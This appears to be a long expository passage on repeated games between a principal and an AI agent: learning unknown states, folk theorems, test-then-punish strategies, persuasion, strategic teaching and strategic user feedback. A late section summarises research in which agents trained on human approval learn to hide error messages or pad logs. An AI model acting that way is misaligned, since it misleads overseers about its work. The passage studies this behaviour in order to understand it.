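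The public signal gives the players a shared basis for deciding when to change their behaviour. Sugaya and Yamamoto say that most earlier work, including both of Wiseman's papers, focuses on equilibria in which players ignore their private information. In the archive game, the agent would ignore what it had found and wait for the public signal to show that the archive was useful.

A weak public signal can be enough if the players are willing to wait. Suppose the signal matches the true state 60% of the time, independently in each round. The majority signal over 100 rounds is right about 97% of the time, and over 1,000 rounds it is almost always right. But for players with an effective horizon of 100 rounds, waiting even 100 rounds would use up most of the value of the relationship.

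Wiseman also shows that the players don't need the public signal if their private signals of everyone's realised payoffs are very closely correlated. A player who sees a find can then be nearly certain that the other saw it too.

Sugaya and Yamamoto obtain a folk theorem with private signals that need not be nearly identical, as long as each player's signals say something about the other's. They divide the game into blocks, an approach they trace partly to Wiseman's 2012 paper. With two players, a block works roughly as follows:

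1. Each player privately decides, for each possible state, whether to reward or punish the other.
2. One player spends T rounds gathering signals and forms a view of the state. The other then does the same.
3. Each reports its conclusion through its choice of actions, and the two coordinate their play accordingly.
4. At the end, they report the signals behind their conclusions, also through actions, and use them to adjust the punishments in the next block.

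Each new block relies only on new signals, so a mistaken conclusion does no lasting damage. Because the players' signals are correlated, a player can detect false reports by comparing them with its own signals. But a report may look honest if the state is A and false if it is B. The player who receives it then chooses later actions that would hurt the other player only in state B, much as assigning text did in the earlier example.

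### Equilibria in which nobody learns

Wiseman's theorem identifies payoffs that players can reach by learning the state, but it doesn't imply that every equilibrium has such payoffs. That is the most natural reading of "partial" in the titles. For example, the archive game also has an equilibrium at every δ in which neither player ever searches. Each expects the other to skip, so searching would only lower a player's own payoff by 1. The players never learn whether the archive is useful, and both get 0.

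Learning the state doesn't guarantee efficiency either. Like the folk theorem, Wiseman's theorem covers inefficient payoffs. Two patient players could discover that the archive is useful and then search together in only one round in ten, averaging 0.1 each instead of 1.

The same range of outcomes can occur when the players' interests don't conflict. Luo and Wolitzky (2026), in *Folk Theorems for Social Learning*, study players who each receive one private signal about the state and then see each other's actions but no payoffs. Each player's payoff depends only on the state and its own action.

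Suppose a new habit has a 20% chance of being beneficial, people should take it up only if they think it will probably help, and each person's signal is right 70% of the time. A favourable signal raises a person's estimate of that chance to only 37%. If everyone does what looks best at the time, nobody takes up the habit, so nobody can infer anyone else's signal from their actions.

The players can escape if a few "bellwethers" act on their signals anyway. If there are two bellwethers and both take up the habit, an observer now puts the chance that the habit helps at 58% before considering their own signal. A favourable signal raises this to 76%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 37%. People with different signals will therefore act differently, which reveals all the remaining signals. A bellwether accepts an expected loss at first because its action may lead others to reveal their signals.

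Luo and Wolitzky prove that with two states, two actions and two signals, a large enough group of patient players has an equilibrium in which everyone gets nearly the full-information payoff. They also prove that there is another equilibrium in which everyone gets little more than they could by ignoring the others. Such an equilibrium can exist even if players would reveal their signals by choosing the action that looked best, because each fears that acting on a signal would make the others wait longer to act on theirs.

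### An equilibrium is not a learning method

These theorems show that suitable strategies exist, but they don't give the two players an algorithm for finding them. In the archive game, both players need to know the prior probability that the archive is useful and how often a search of a useful archive succeeds. They also need to expect the same plan.

An ex post equilibrium needs no prior, because each player's strategy is a best reply in every state. Fudenberg and Yamamoto use this approach, as do Sugaya and Yamamoto. Every player must get at least its minmax payoff in every state, which is impossible in the archive game if anyone searches before knowing the state. In a useless archive, any search pushes the players' total payoff below 0, so at least one of them would do better by never searching. The only ex post equilibrium is therefore for both players to skip every round.

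Agreeing on a plan can be just as difficult. Suppose the agent expects the players to take turns, with the principal searching first, while the principal expects both to search at once. The agent doesn't search in round 1, and the principal interprets this as a refusal and never searches again. Both players could earn 0 from then on, even if the first search showed that the archive was useful. The theorem provides no procedure for discovering the misunderstanding.

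## Repeated games in which actions are also hard to observe

In the archive game, both players could see who had skipped a search, so they never mistook a skipped search for evidence that the archive was useless. Many principals see only results. A disappointing result may then mean that the work is worth less than the players believed, that somebody didn't do it, or that they were unlucky.

### One bad result, several explanations

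Suppose the principal and the agent produce a newsletter together. In each round, the principal privately decides whether to work on editing or shirk, and the agent privately decides whether to work on research or shirk. Both then see one of three outcomes: letters from readers, a mention in the press, or no response. The principal's work brings letters 40% of the time. The agent's work brings a press mention 40% of the time if the market for research is strong and 30% of the time if it is weak. Neither player knows whether the market is strong or weak.

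| What happened | Letters | Press mention | No response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both worked, strong market | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Both worked, weak market | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Agent worked in three rounds out of four, strong market | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Agent shirked, either market | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Principal shirked, strong market | 0% | 40% | 60% |

Suppose the principal works, considers the two markets equally likely and expects the agent to shirk in 10% of rounds. After one round with no response, there is a 32% chance that the agent worked in a strong market and was unlucky, a 47% chance that it worked in a weak market, and a 21% chance that it shirked.

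More rounds help with some of this confusion. If press mentions stop altogether, the agent is almost certainly shirking. But the second and third rows of the table are identical, so no amount of data can distinguish an honest agent in a weak market from one that shirks a quarter of the time in a strong market.

The players' beliefs can also diverge, even though they see the same outcomes. If the agent secretly shirks and there is no response, it learns nothing about the market, but a principal who thinks the agent worked lowers its estimate that the market is strong from 50% to 40%. Each player then has to guess what the other believes, and these guesses become harder to track with every round.

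### Strategies that are optimal in every state

Fudenberg and Yamamoto avoid this problem by using ex post equilibria, in which each player's strategy is a best reply in every state, so beliefs about the state don't matter. In their version, the perfect public ex post equilibrium, strategies depend only on the public signals and remain best replies in every state after any sequence of those signals.

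Players can still adapt to the state, because the signals they see depend on it. In an example from Fudenberg and Yamamoto, two players can coordinate on either of two plans. The first gives each player a payoff of 2 in state A and 1 in state B, and the second gives each 1 in A and 2 in B. Neither player gains by abandoning either plan alone. Suppose they follow the first plan for one round, see a public signal that indicates the true state 90% of the time, and then always follow the better plan for the indicated state. Very patient players average about 1.9 in both states. If they always used the same plan, they would get 2 in one state and only 1 in the other. In this example, neither player can influence the signal about the state, so neither has a reason to deviate in the first round.

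In the newsletter game, the players' actions do affect the signals. Letters and press mentions are each worth 10 to both players, and working costs 5. If both work, each player's average payoff is 3 in a strong market and 2 in a weak one. Working alone brings a player only 4 or 3 before the cost of 5, so both would shirk and get 0 if they played once. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma in both markets, and the players need to use the signals to punish shirking.

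### The full-rank conditions

Fudenberg and Yamamoto give three conditions under which the signals are informative enough. To check them, we hold the other player's action fixed and write the signal probabilities for each action as a row of a matrix. The rank of the matrix is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others.

| Condition | Rows of the matrix | Required rank | Confusion it rules out |
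|---|---|---|---|
| Individual full rank | One player's actions in one state | The number of rows | Between that player's own actions |
| Pairwise full rank | Two players' actions in the same state | The number of rows minus 1 | Between one player's deviation and the other's |
| Statewise full rank | A player's actions in one state and the same or another player's in a different state | The number of rows | Between a deviation and a different state |

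The first condition must hold for every combination of actions the players start from. For the other two, it's enough that each pair of players and states has some combination of actions that satisfies the condition.

In the newsletter game with a strong market, pairwise full rank holds at the profile where both players work. The principal's rows are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for working and (0, 0.4, 0.6) for shirking, which stops letters. The agent's rows are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for working and (0.4, 0, 0.6) for shirking, which stops press mentions. The row for both working appears twice, which is why the condition requires a rank one less than the number of rows. The three distinct rows are linearly independent, so the rank is 3, as required.

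Statewise full rank fails. The agent's rows in a weak market are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0, 0.6). The first is three-quarters of the agent's working row in a strong market plus a quarter of its shirking row. Four independent rows would need at least four possible signals anyway, and the newsletter has three.

A folk theorem holds if all three conditions are met. As in Wiseman's theorem, each state has its own target payoffs, which must be feasible and give every player more than its minmax payoff in that state. As long as these targets can vary freely in every direction, sufficiently patient players have a perfect public ex post equilibrium that achieves them. The players do as well as if they had known from the start what the state was and how their actions affect the signals.

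### A partnership in which the theorem holds

Fudenberg and Yamamoto compare two partnerships, each with two possible states. In the first, the players don't know whose work leads to which outcome. The newsletter example can illustrate this with simple numbers. In state A, the principal's work brings letters and the agent's brings press mentions. In state B, it is the other way round. Each player's work succeeds 40% of the time in either state, so the state doesn't affect their payoffs, only who is to blame if the letters stop.

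While the principal and the agent both work, the outcomes are the same in either state, so the players learn nothing about the state. If the principal rests while the agent works, they can learn it, because the agent attracts only press mentions in state A and only letters in state B.

Three signals are too few for statewise full rank, but Fudenberg and Yamamoto show that a weaker condition is enough here. It requires a score for each signal that lets the players shift promised payoffs between states without changing anyone's incentives. Suppose that, while the principal rests and the agent works, a press mention scores 10 and anything else scores 0. In state A the score averages 4, and the principal can't change that average because its own work there would bring letters. In state B the score is always 0, and the agent can't change that either.

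The players can therefore add the score to the principal's future payoff in state A and subtract it from the agent's future payoff in state B, which raises the principal's expected payoff in A without lowering the agent's in B. Similar scores exist for every other pair of players and states, so trade-offs between states do not limit what the players can achieve. Within each state, the known-state folk theorem applies. With enough patience, the players can come close to any feasible payoffs that are better for both than mutual shirking, including 3 each.

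### A partnership with entangled states

The second partnership has the structure of the original newsletter game, where the state determines how productive one player's work is. The players can learn the state because, when both work, press mentions are more frequent in a strong market. If they knew the state, the folk theorem would apply in each market. But however patient they are, no perfect public ex post equilibrium has them working together in nearly every round in both markets.

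Fudenberg and Yamamoto call the states "entangled". Honest work in a weak market produces results between those of honest work in a strong market and those of shirking, so punishing results that look like shirking also punishes an honest agent in a weak market.

We can calculate the loss by adding the principal's payoff in a strong market to the agent's payoff in a weak one. If both players always worked, the sum would be 3 + 2 = 5. Let S be the highest sum any of these equilibria can reach, and suppose both work in the current round.

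1. In a weak market, the agent gains 2 now by shirking, since it saves 5 and loses 3. To deter this, its future payoff must be higher after a press mention than after no response. If G is the difference, 0.3δG must be at least 2(1 − δ).
2. Press mentions are ten percentage points less frequent in a weak market than in a strong one. The agent's future payoff is therefore 0.1G lower on average than it would be at the strong market's frequencies.
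3. After any signal, the two future payoffs add up to at most S. Their average sum is therefore at most S − 0.1G.
4. The current round contributes 5, so S ≤ 5(1 − δ) + δ(S − 0.1G). By step 1, δ × 0.1G is at least ⅔(1 − δ), so S is at most 5 − ⅔, or about 4.33.

The discount factor cancels, so the gap remains however patient the players are. Rounds in which somebody shirks don't help either, because they add at most 3 to the sum. Fudenberg and Yamamoto's numbers give a wider gap, with a limit of 1.25 compared with 11.1 from working together. In their example, always working together would leave the first player with −9.4 in the worse state, below its minmax payoff of 0. But if patient players knew the state, they could let the first player rest in some rounds and come close to a sum of 21.6.

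An extra signal could distinguish a strong market from a weak one. Suppose a reader survey also comes out each round and is favourable 70% of the time in a strong market and 30% in a weak one, whatever the players do and however the newsletter is received. There are now six possible signals, all three full-rank conditions hold, and the folk theorem applies. So the principal would gain more from a measure of the market that the agent can't influence than from a longer record of press mentions.

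The limit of 4.33 applies only to equilibria that work for every belief about the state. Fudenberg and Yamamoto note that players may be able to achieve more in other equilibria, where strategies can depend on a shared prior. Their folk theorem uses a series of linear programs to identify the payoffs that patient players can reach, but it gives no explicit strategies for reaching them.

### Knowing that the other player knows

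Sugaya and Yamamoto (2020) do construct explicit strategies for players who learn about the state only from private signals, but they assume that actions are visible. Even with visible actions, it isn't enough for each player to learn the state. Suppose a special issue gives each player a payoff of 3 if the market is strong and both prepare for it, but a player who prepares alone loses 6. An agent certain that the market is strong should still hold back if it thinks the principal is only 60% likely to prepare, because its expected payoff from preparing is 3 × 0.6 − 6 × 0.4 = −0.6. The principal may hesitate for the same reason, even if it is also certain about the market.

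The players need the state to become common knowledge, or nearly so. Each must know it, know that the other knows it, know that the other knows that they know it, and so on. Sugaya and Yamamoto call this process common learning. Cripps, Ely, Mailath and Samuelson showed in 2008 that it occurs when people receive independent draws of private signals over time and take no actions. When players act strategically, their actions affect the signals, and each player also learns from what the other does.

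The folk theorem of Sugaya and Yamamoto needs two conditions on the signals. The first, described in the last section, ensures that no player can stop the others from learning the state. It has the same name as the statewise full rank condition above, but is much easier to satisfy.

The second condition, correlated learning, requires each player's signals to be informative about the other's. Suppose each player hears one reader's comment per round, and comments are favourable 70% of the time in a strong market and 30% in a weak one. In a strong market, the principal has an 85% chance of hearing a favourable comment if the agent hears one, and a 35% chance if the agent hears an unfavourable one.

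Suppose that 30% of the agent's comments have been favourable, as is typical of a weak market. If the market were in fact strong, the agent should expect the principal to have heard 0.3 × 85% + 0.7 × 35% = 50% favourable comments instead of the usual 70%. The condition requires such a difference. If the players' comments were independent given the state of the market, the agent would expect 70% whatever it had heard, and the principal could not use its signals to check the agent's reports. Sugaya and Yamamoto give an example with independent signals in which ex post equilibria can't come close to efficiency.

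Sugaya and Yamamoto's construction uses the blocks of learning, reporting and coordinated play described in the last section. The hardest part is making honest reports optimal in every state. If one player adjusted the other's future payoffs so that every report was equally good, the adjustments would trigger punishments even when both were honest, and those punishments would waste payoffs. The construction therefore makes the reporting player indifferent between reports only after some of the signals the other player might have seen. Honesty is then almost optimal, and a detailed report at the end of the block provides the remaining incentive.

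When players report honestly, their private signals become public, so the state becomes common knowledge over time. However, the blocks can be very long. If each player gathers signals for T rounds, a block lasts 2T + 1 + T² + 4T rounds. With T = 100, that is 10,601 rounds, of which the players spend 10,000 on coordinated play and 601 on learning and reporting. A smaller T shortens the block, but learning and reporting then take up a larger share of it, 61 of 161 rounds when T = 10.

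### When the actions are hidden too

A longer 2019 version of Sugaya and Yamamoto's work extends the folk theorem to hidden actions, under stronger conditions on the signals. Each player must learn about the state while the other may be secretly trying to mislead it. In the newsletter game, for example, an agent could make a strong market look weak by shirking now and then.

To prevent this, each player converts its signals into a score whose average depends on the state but not on the other player's action. In the newsletter game, the principal could base its score on the reader survey but not on press mentions and non-responses, because a score that the agent can't influence has to treat those two alike and would then average the same in both markets. A player whose score doesn't clearly point to either state relies on the other player's report.

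Reporting also becomes much slower, because the players see each other's messages only through noise. To report one yes-or-no item, a player repeats the same action for T rounds, so that the other can infer the message from how often each signal appears. In the simplest case, where each player has two actions and two signals, each has 4T items to report. The first stage of the report alone takes 4T² rounds, or 40,000 when T = 100, and the coordinated play takes T³ rounds, or a million. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible for sufficiently patient players, but few real relationships would last long enough to use this method.

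### Testing before punishing

Some organisations, such as anti-doping authorities, already use statistics to decide when to punish. They test whether an athlete's biological measurements over time are consistent with natural variation. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) turns this approach into explicit strategies for repeated games. The players know the payoffs and see each other's actions, but can't see the probabilities with which the others chose them.

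Suppose the agent has agreed to check every fact in about half of its reports, flipping a coin for each report so that nobody can predict which ones it will check. The principal later sees which reports the agent checked. Ten unchecked reports in a row could be chance, or the agent may have stopped flipping the coin. If the principal punished every suspicious run, cooperation would soon end, but if it never did, the agent could stop checking without being punished.

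In the first strategy, the principal keeps a running product that starts at 1. After each report, the principal uses the agent's earlier reports to estimate how likely that report was. It then divides the estimate by the agreed probability of 1/2 and multiplies the running product by the result. To keep early estimates moderate, it counts one imaginary report of each kind among the earlier reports. The agent monitors the principal in the same way.

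The players choose γ in advance and switch permanently to punishment when either product reaches 2/γ. If both players follow the agreement, neither product tends to grow, and by Ville's inequality the chance that any given product ever reaches 2/γ is at most γ/2. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most γ, however long they play.

If the agent never checks, the product after n reports is 2ⁿ/(n + 1). It reaches 28.4 after eight reports and 51.2 after nine. With γ = 5% the threshold is 40, so the principal detects the deviation after nine. A smaller deviation takes far longer to detect:

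| Highest chance of a false alarm | Reports until detection if the agent never checks | Reports until detection if it skips 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | About 320 |
| 1% | 12 | About 400 |
| 0.1% | 15 | About 520 |

The last column assumes that the agent's record stays close to 60%. The general bound that Capitaine and colleagues prove is much looser. For γ = 5% and a deviation of ten percentage points, its first term alone is about 3,000 rounds, and another term grows as the deviation shrinks, in proportion to one over the deviation's fifth power.

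Given such a test, Capitaine and colleagues prove an approximate folk theorem for any target payoffs at least as high as the punishment payoffs. The players receive at least a fraction 1 − γ of the target, and no player can gain more than a small amount from a deviation the theorem covers. When deviations are detected later, the players must be more patient, because the punishment also comes later.

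The theorem covers only an agent that deviates in the same way from the start, because a good record can protect an agent that deviates later. If the agent has checked exactly half of its first 1,000 reports and then stops checking, the product takes about 125 more reports to reach 40, instead of the nine it takes when the agent never checks at all. It takes longer because the earlier honest behaviour has pushed the product down to 0.04, and the old reports keep the estimated probability of skipping close to 1/2.

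### Testing one batch at a time

The second strategy divides the game into batches and tests separately whether the frequencies in each batch match the agreement, so a good record in one batch gives no protection in the next. Suppose a batch has 100 reports, and the principal punishes the agent if the number of unchecked reports is too far from 50. The agent can also keep count, so it can skip as many checks as the test allows.

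| Difference from 50 that triggers punishment | Chance of a false alarm per batch | Average time until a false alarm | Extra checks the agent can safely skip per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 5.7% | About 1,800 reports | 9 |
| 15 or more | 0.35% | About 28,000 reports | 14 |
| 20 or more | 0.008% | About 1.3 million reports | 19 |

The batch strategy works against any pattern of deviation, and after nearly all histories each player's strategy remains close to a best reply. But each new batch brings another chance of a false alarm. Capitaine and colleagues prove that if the agreed behaviour is random and the test isn't too lenient, the players are certain to punish each other eventually, even if neither has deviated. In their theorem, the punishment starts late enough that the players lose little, but the researchers note that it may seem unfair and may deter players who dislike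 risk.

The guarantee's formula gives batches of about 1.1 million rounds for two players with two actions each, when the allowed error is 0.1 on payoffs between 0 and 1. The players' effective horizon would have to be between about 180 million and 360 million rounds. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so batches much smaller than this could work in practice.

Both strategies also depend on knowing exactly what honest behaviour looks like. In the newsletter game, honest work brings press mentions in 40% of rounds in a strong market and 30% in a weak one. Without the survey, any test that rarely punishes an honest agent in a weak market will just as rarely punish an agent who works only three rounds out of four in a strong market.

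## When principal or agent gains by distorting the feedback

In the newsletter game, luck made the signals noisy. A player who knows something the other doesn't may also blur the signals on purpose.

### An informed player who hides what it knows

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler introduced the standard model of this problem in the 1960s. Two players repeat the same game, and whatever one gains, the other loses. Only one player knows the state, which never changes. The other sees the informed player's actions but not the payoffs. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) gives an example in which a patient informed player should never act on what it knows.

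Suppose the principal and a rival run newspapers, and the principal knows which of two towns, A or B, has a good story. Each round, each sends a reporter to one town. If the principal's reporter goes to the right town and the rival's goes to the other, the principal gains 1 and the rival loses 1. Otherwise both get 0. At first, the rival thinks the story is in A with probability p.

Suppose p is 1/2. In a single round, the principal would send its reporter to the right town and gain 1/2 on average, since the rival could only guess. But in a repeated game, the rival sees where the reporter went and covers the same town from then on, so the principal gets 0 in every later round.

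The principal can instead ignore what it knows and send its reporter to A with probability x in every round. The rival then loses px on average if it covers B and (1 − p)(1 − x) if it covers A. The principal does best by choosing x = 1 − p, which makes these losses equal and gives it p(1 − p) per round. With p = 1/2, that is 1/4 per round for as long as they play, because the reporter's movements reveal nothing. Revealing the town in the first round gives the principal only (1 − δ)/2, which is less than 1/4 for any δ above 1/2.

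The principal could also reveal a little by choosing a town once, picking the right one with probability 3/4. The rival's belief in A would then move to either 3/4 or 1/4. Aumann and Maschler showed that an informed player can produce any spread of beliefs that averages to the original one. In the long run, the player can guarantee the highest average payoff that such a spread allows, and no more. Spreading the beliefs doesn't help here. The payoff p(1 − p) is 3/16 at both 3/4 and 1/4, less than the 1/4 the principal gets by revealing nothing.

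How much the informed player should reveal depends on the game. In another of Renault's examples, the informed player can guarantee a payoff of only 0 per round by revealing everything or nothing, but 1 per round by revealing just enough to move the other player's belief to 3/4 or 1/4. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends the formula for what the informed player can guarantee to a wider class of long-run payoffs. But in some of those games, the other player has no strategy that stops the informed player from getting more than that amount.

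### Between conflict and shared interests

When payoffs are shared, an honest signal helps both sides. A principal and an AI agent may have only partly aligned interests, for instance if the agent's provider earns money in a way the principal doesn't fully like. Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, gives a one-round game of this kind.

Suppose an agent chooses what to put in a newsletter without knowing whether sport or politics attracts more readers. The principal does know. The agent earns more by matching the readers' taste. The principal wants each issue to be mostly about one topic, whichever it is, with some of the other.

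| Newsletter | Principal's payoff | Agent's payoff if readers prefer sport | Agent's payoff if readers prefer politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sport | 1 | 10 | −8 |
| Mostly sport | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Even mix | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Mostly politics | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| All politics | 1 | −8 | 10 |

If the principal says nothing and the agent thinks both topics are equally likely to be popular, the agent chooses a safe, even mix of the two and the principal gets 0. If the principal always tells the truth, the agent covers only the popular topic and the principal gets 1. But if the principal names the popular topic with probability 3/4, the agent does best by writing mostly about the named topic, and the principal gets 3. The agent then averages 6, compared with 10 if the principal were honest and 5 if it were silent.

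If the principal made a new error in each round, like the one in the report-writing example, the agent would soon learn which topic is popular and cover nothing else. To keep its advantage over many rounds, the principal has to decide once whether to tell the truth and then repeat the same comment every round, so that the agent learns nothing more after the first.

An agent that wrongly treated the comments as independent would be 90% confident after two of them and would switch to a single topic. The switch would lower the principal's payoff from 3 to 1 and the agent's average payoff from 6 to 5.5.

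### Strategic teaching

The human who made one paperclip and one staple was teaching the robot for the benefit of both human and robot. When a principal's and an agent's interests conflict, the principal can teach strategically, for example by leading the agent to expect a reward and then withdrawing it.

In the earlier contract example, moderate effort costs the agent 1 and brings the principal 4, while large effort costs 2 and brings 6. Suppose the principal can pay only a share of what the effort brings in. The agent chooses its effort before seeing the current share, so it goes by the average share so far. A constant share of 1/4 is just enough to induce moderate effort, and 1/2 is just enough to induce large effort. In both cases the principal keeps 3 per round, the most it can get from any constant share.

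But suppose the principal pays half for 500 rounds and nothing for the next 500. The agent makes a large effort in the first 500 rounds. Once the payments stop, the average share falls gradually from 1/2 to 1/4, which is still enough for the agent to make a moderate effort. The principal keeps 3 per round in the first 500 rounds and 4 in the next 500, for an average of 3.5.

The agent gains 500 points in the first half and loses 500 in the second. Its total is 0, and no fixed level of effort would have earned more, so it has no regret. It still clearly made a mistake, which swap regret detects by measuring what the agent would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Here, replacing moderate effort with no effort would have saved it 500 points.

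Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, work out how much a principal can gain or lose when the agent learns in this way. Their benchmark, U*, is the most the principal could average if it announced its strategy and the agent always gave the best response. In the example, U* is 3. They prove three results about the principal's average payoff over T rounds:

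- **Against a no-regret agent**, the principal can get at least U* minus a term of order √(R/T), where R is the agent's regret. It can use one fixed strategy and only needs to know a bound on R.
- **Against an agent with low swap regret S**, the principal can get at most U* plus a term of order S/T, even if it knows the agent's algorithm and keeps changing its strategy.
- **Against a mean-based agent**, which nearly always picks the action with the best record so far, the principal can sometimes do much better than U*.

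The principal's possible loss is larger than its possible gain because the agent's mistakes can be concentrated in some of the rounds. An agent that loses 0.01 per round on average might take an action that is worse for itself by 0.1 in a tenth of rounds. Each of those actions could lower the principal's payoff by a whole point, or 0.1 per round on average. If regret and swap regret both grow as √T, then ignoring constants, the bound on the principal's gain falls to 0.1 after 100 rounds, while the bound on its loss falls to 0.1 after 10,000 rounds.

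Lin and Chen's agent learns how to respond to the principal, not what the principal values. Lin and Chen measure its regret in its own payoffs, so it may have no swap regret while doing nothing useful for the principal, if the incentives reward that. The results therefore concern whether a principal can rely on incentives while the agent is still learning, and don't show that the agent will discover θ.

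### An agent that threatens to opt out

The upper limit on the principal's gain also requires that the agent have no private information. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2026) studies an agent with a private type that never changes. The agent acts for itself, like an advertiser bidding on a platform. The principal, like the platform, sets the terms and may adapt them to the agent's behaviour.

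Suppose an advertisement is worth either 0.3 or 0.4 to the agent, with equal probability. The agent can bid high and pay the principal's price, or bid low and get nothing. The principal first sets a price of 0.35. The agent learns to bid high if the advertisement is worth 0.4 and low if it is worth 0.3, so the principal soon finds out the value. The principal then charges just below that value, 0.39 or 0.29, for the rest of the game and takes nearly all the gains from trade.

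Low swap regret doesn't protect the agent here. An agent that values the advertisement at 0.4 is right to buy it at a price of 0.39, so the purchase adds no regret. Okumura proves that a principal who knows the agent's algorithm can exploit every no-regret algorithm in this setting, including those with low swap regret.

A principal who had to choose one price and keep it would charge 0.3, because it would always sell at that price but sell only half the time at 0.4. The agent with the higher value would then keep 0.1 per round. Okumura constructs an algorithm that guarantees each type at least what it would keep under the principal's best fixed terms, in the long run. The simpler of two versions works as follows:

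1. **Try everything.** The agent takes each action the same number of times in a set order, whatever its type, so its behaviour gives nothing away. It records the results and the prices.
2. **Choose and monitor.** It switches to the action that paid best and keeps checking whether the results and prices still match the record.
3. **Opt out.** If they differ by more than chance would explain, it stops trading for good.

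The agent's choice in the second step may reveal its type, but by then the principal can't raise the price noticeably without losing all future trade. A patient principal therefore does best to act as if it had committed to fixed terms at the start. If the terms really are fixed, the agent rarely opts out, and the more elaborate version also keeps its regret on the order of √T, up to logarithmic factors. Both versions need at least one more action than there are types, so the agent in the example would need a third possible bid.

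The threat works because the principal knows the agent's algorithm in advance and the agent is committed to it. The agent would also opt out if a platform changed its prices for an innocent reason. The method also makes little sense for an assistant whose only purpose is to serve the principal, since opting out would deprive the principal of its help.

But a principal can be in the bidder's position. If an assistant's provider sets its fee after learning how much each report is worth to the user, honest feedback may raise the fee, which gives the user a reason to seem less satisfied than they are.

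### How people change their feedback

People change their behaviour when they know an algorithm is learning from it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) recruited 750 people to use a music player they had built, and analysed data from 657 of them. They told a random half to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the others that the study was about the general population's taste in music.

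Participants listened to music for five minutes as they normally would. Before a second five-minute session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another that it would pay more attention to listening time. They told a third group neither. Songs were chosen at random for every group, so only the participants' beliefs about the algorithm differed.

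| Comparison in the second session | Difference in songs liked or disliked |
|---|---|
| Told that likes mattered, compared with told nothing | 2.9 more |
| Told that listening time mattered, compared with told nothing | 3.0 fewer |
| Expecting recommendations, compared with not expecting them | 3.6 more |

On average, participants rated 11.7 songs when they thought likes mattered and 6.4 when they thought listening time mattered. The instructions about listening time never mentioned likes, so the drop in ratings is hard to explain as an attempt to please the experimenters. Participants who expected recommendations also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, apparently to give the algorithm more to learn from.

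These results show that people adapted their feedback, but not that they falsified it, since someone who presses "like" more often may just be reporting more of the songs they enjoy. The evidence of distortion comes from a survey afterwards. One participant had approved a song they hated to hear similar bands. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed because, like the principal who wanted a varied newsletter, they didn't want a feed full of the same thing.

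About 47% of the answers described clear strategic behaviour on real platforms. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, and its results varied widely over ten sessions. In a survey for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), most users also said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to shape recommendations. Some had done so to influence what other people saw.

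An agent that took ratings at face value would conclude that the participants who rated 11.7 songs on average had much stronger opinions about music than those who rated 6.4. Interpreting the ratings correctly would require knowing what each participant believed about the algorithm. Cen and colleagues controlled those beliefs, but on a real platform people form their own, and an update to the algorithm can change them. The experiment also didn't test whether strategic users get better recommendations.

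### An agent rewarded for looking good

An agent can also distort feedback by influencing what the principal sees. In another of Tomala's games, we can think of the agent as reporting whether its work is sound. The work is sound half the time. The agent gains 1 whenever the principal accepts the work. The principal gains 5 by accepting sound work, loses 10 by accepting faulty work, and gains 1 by redoing the work. If any report persuaded the principal to accept, the agent would also send that report when its work was faulty. In equilibrium, the principal therefore ignores the report and always redoes the work.

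A principal who can't trust the agent's word has to look at evidence, such as a log of what the agent did, but that evidence may be incomplete. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a principal with incomplete evidence trains an agent by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of results, a program infers payoffs from their choices, and the agent learns to maximise those payoffs.

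In one of their examples, an agent installs software for a user who sees only the log, and the agent can hide error messages. To add numbers, suppose an installation succeeds half the time and a success is worth 3. A failure is worth −1 if the user sees the error and −2 if the agent hides it. When the log contains no message, the user assigns probability q to a hidden failure and 1 − q to the agent never having tried, which is worth 0.

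| What the agent does | True average payoff | How it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any error | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides any error | 0.5 | 1.5 − q |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −2q |

If q is below 1/2, hiding errors looks best to the user, and the agent learns to do it. At q = 0.2, hiding errors looks worth 1.3, but its true value is 0.5. If the user knew that the agent always hid errors, q would be 1 and the user would correctly value the policy at 0.5.

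Suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose another program always installs successfully but produces no message, for a payoff of 3. The agent can add a long log, but the user finds it tedious, which lowers the payoff to 2. If the user sees no message and thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the agent did nothing, they will value the silent installation at only 1.5. The agent therefore learns to write the long log.

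Lang and colleagues call the first kind of behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that training for approval produces at least one of them whenever it leads the agent away from the truly best policies. The argument is short:

1. How good a policy looks equals its true payoff, plus the average amount by which the user overestimates it, minus the average amount by which the user underestimates it.
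2. The policy that training produces looks better than the truly best policy but has a lower true payoff.
3. Compared with the best policy, it must therefore make the user overestimate more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate less, which is overjustification. It may do both.

The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the same sequence of events always looks the same to the user. It doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone. Lang and colleagues cite two experimental studies from 2024, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as evidence that this kind of training can produce deceptive behaviour in practice.

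One remedy is to account for the user's limited view during training. In four small simulated cases, the standard method never found the best policy. A method that knew exactly what the user believed found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Even a correct model of the user can leave the payoffs ambiguous. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so the program can't learn from the user's choices how much worse it is when the agent had. Without further assumptions, the program may infer payoffs that still favour hiding errors.

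### Agents that conceal what they can do

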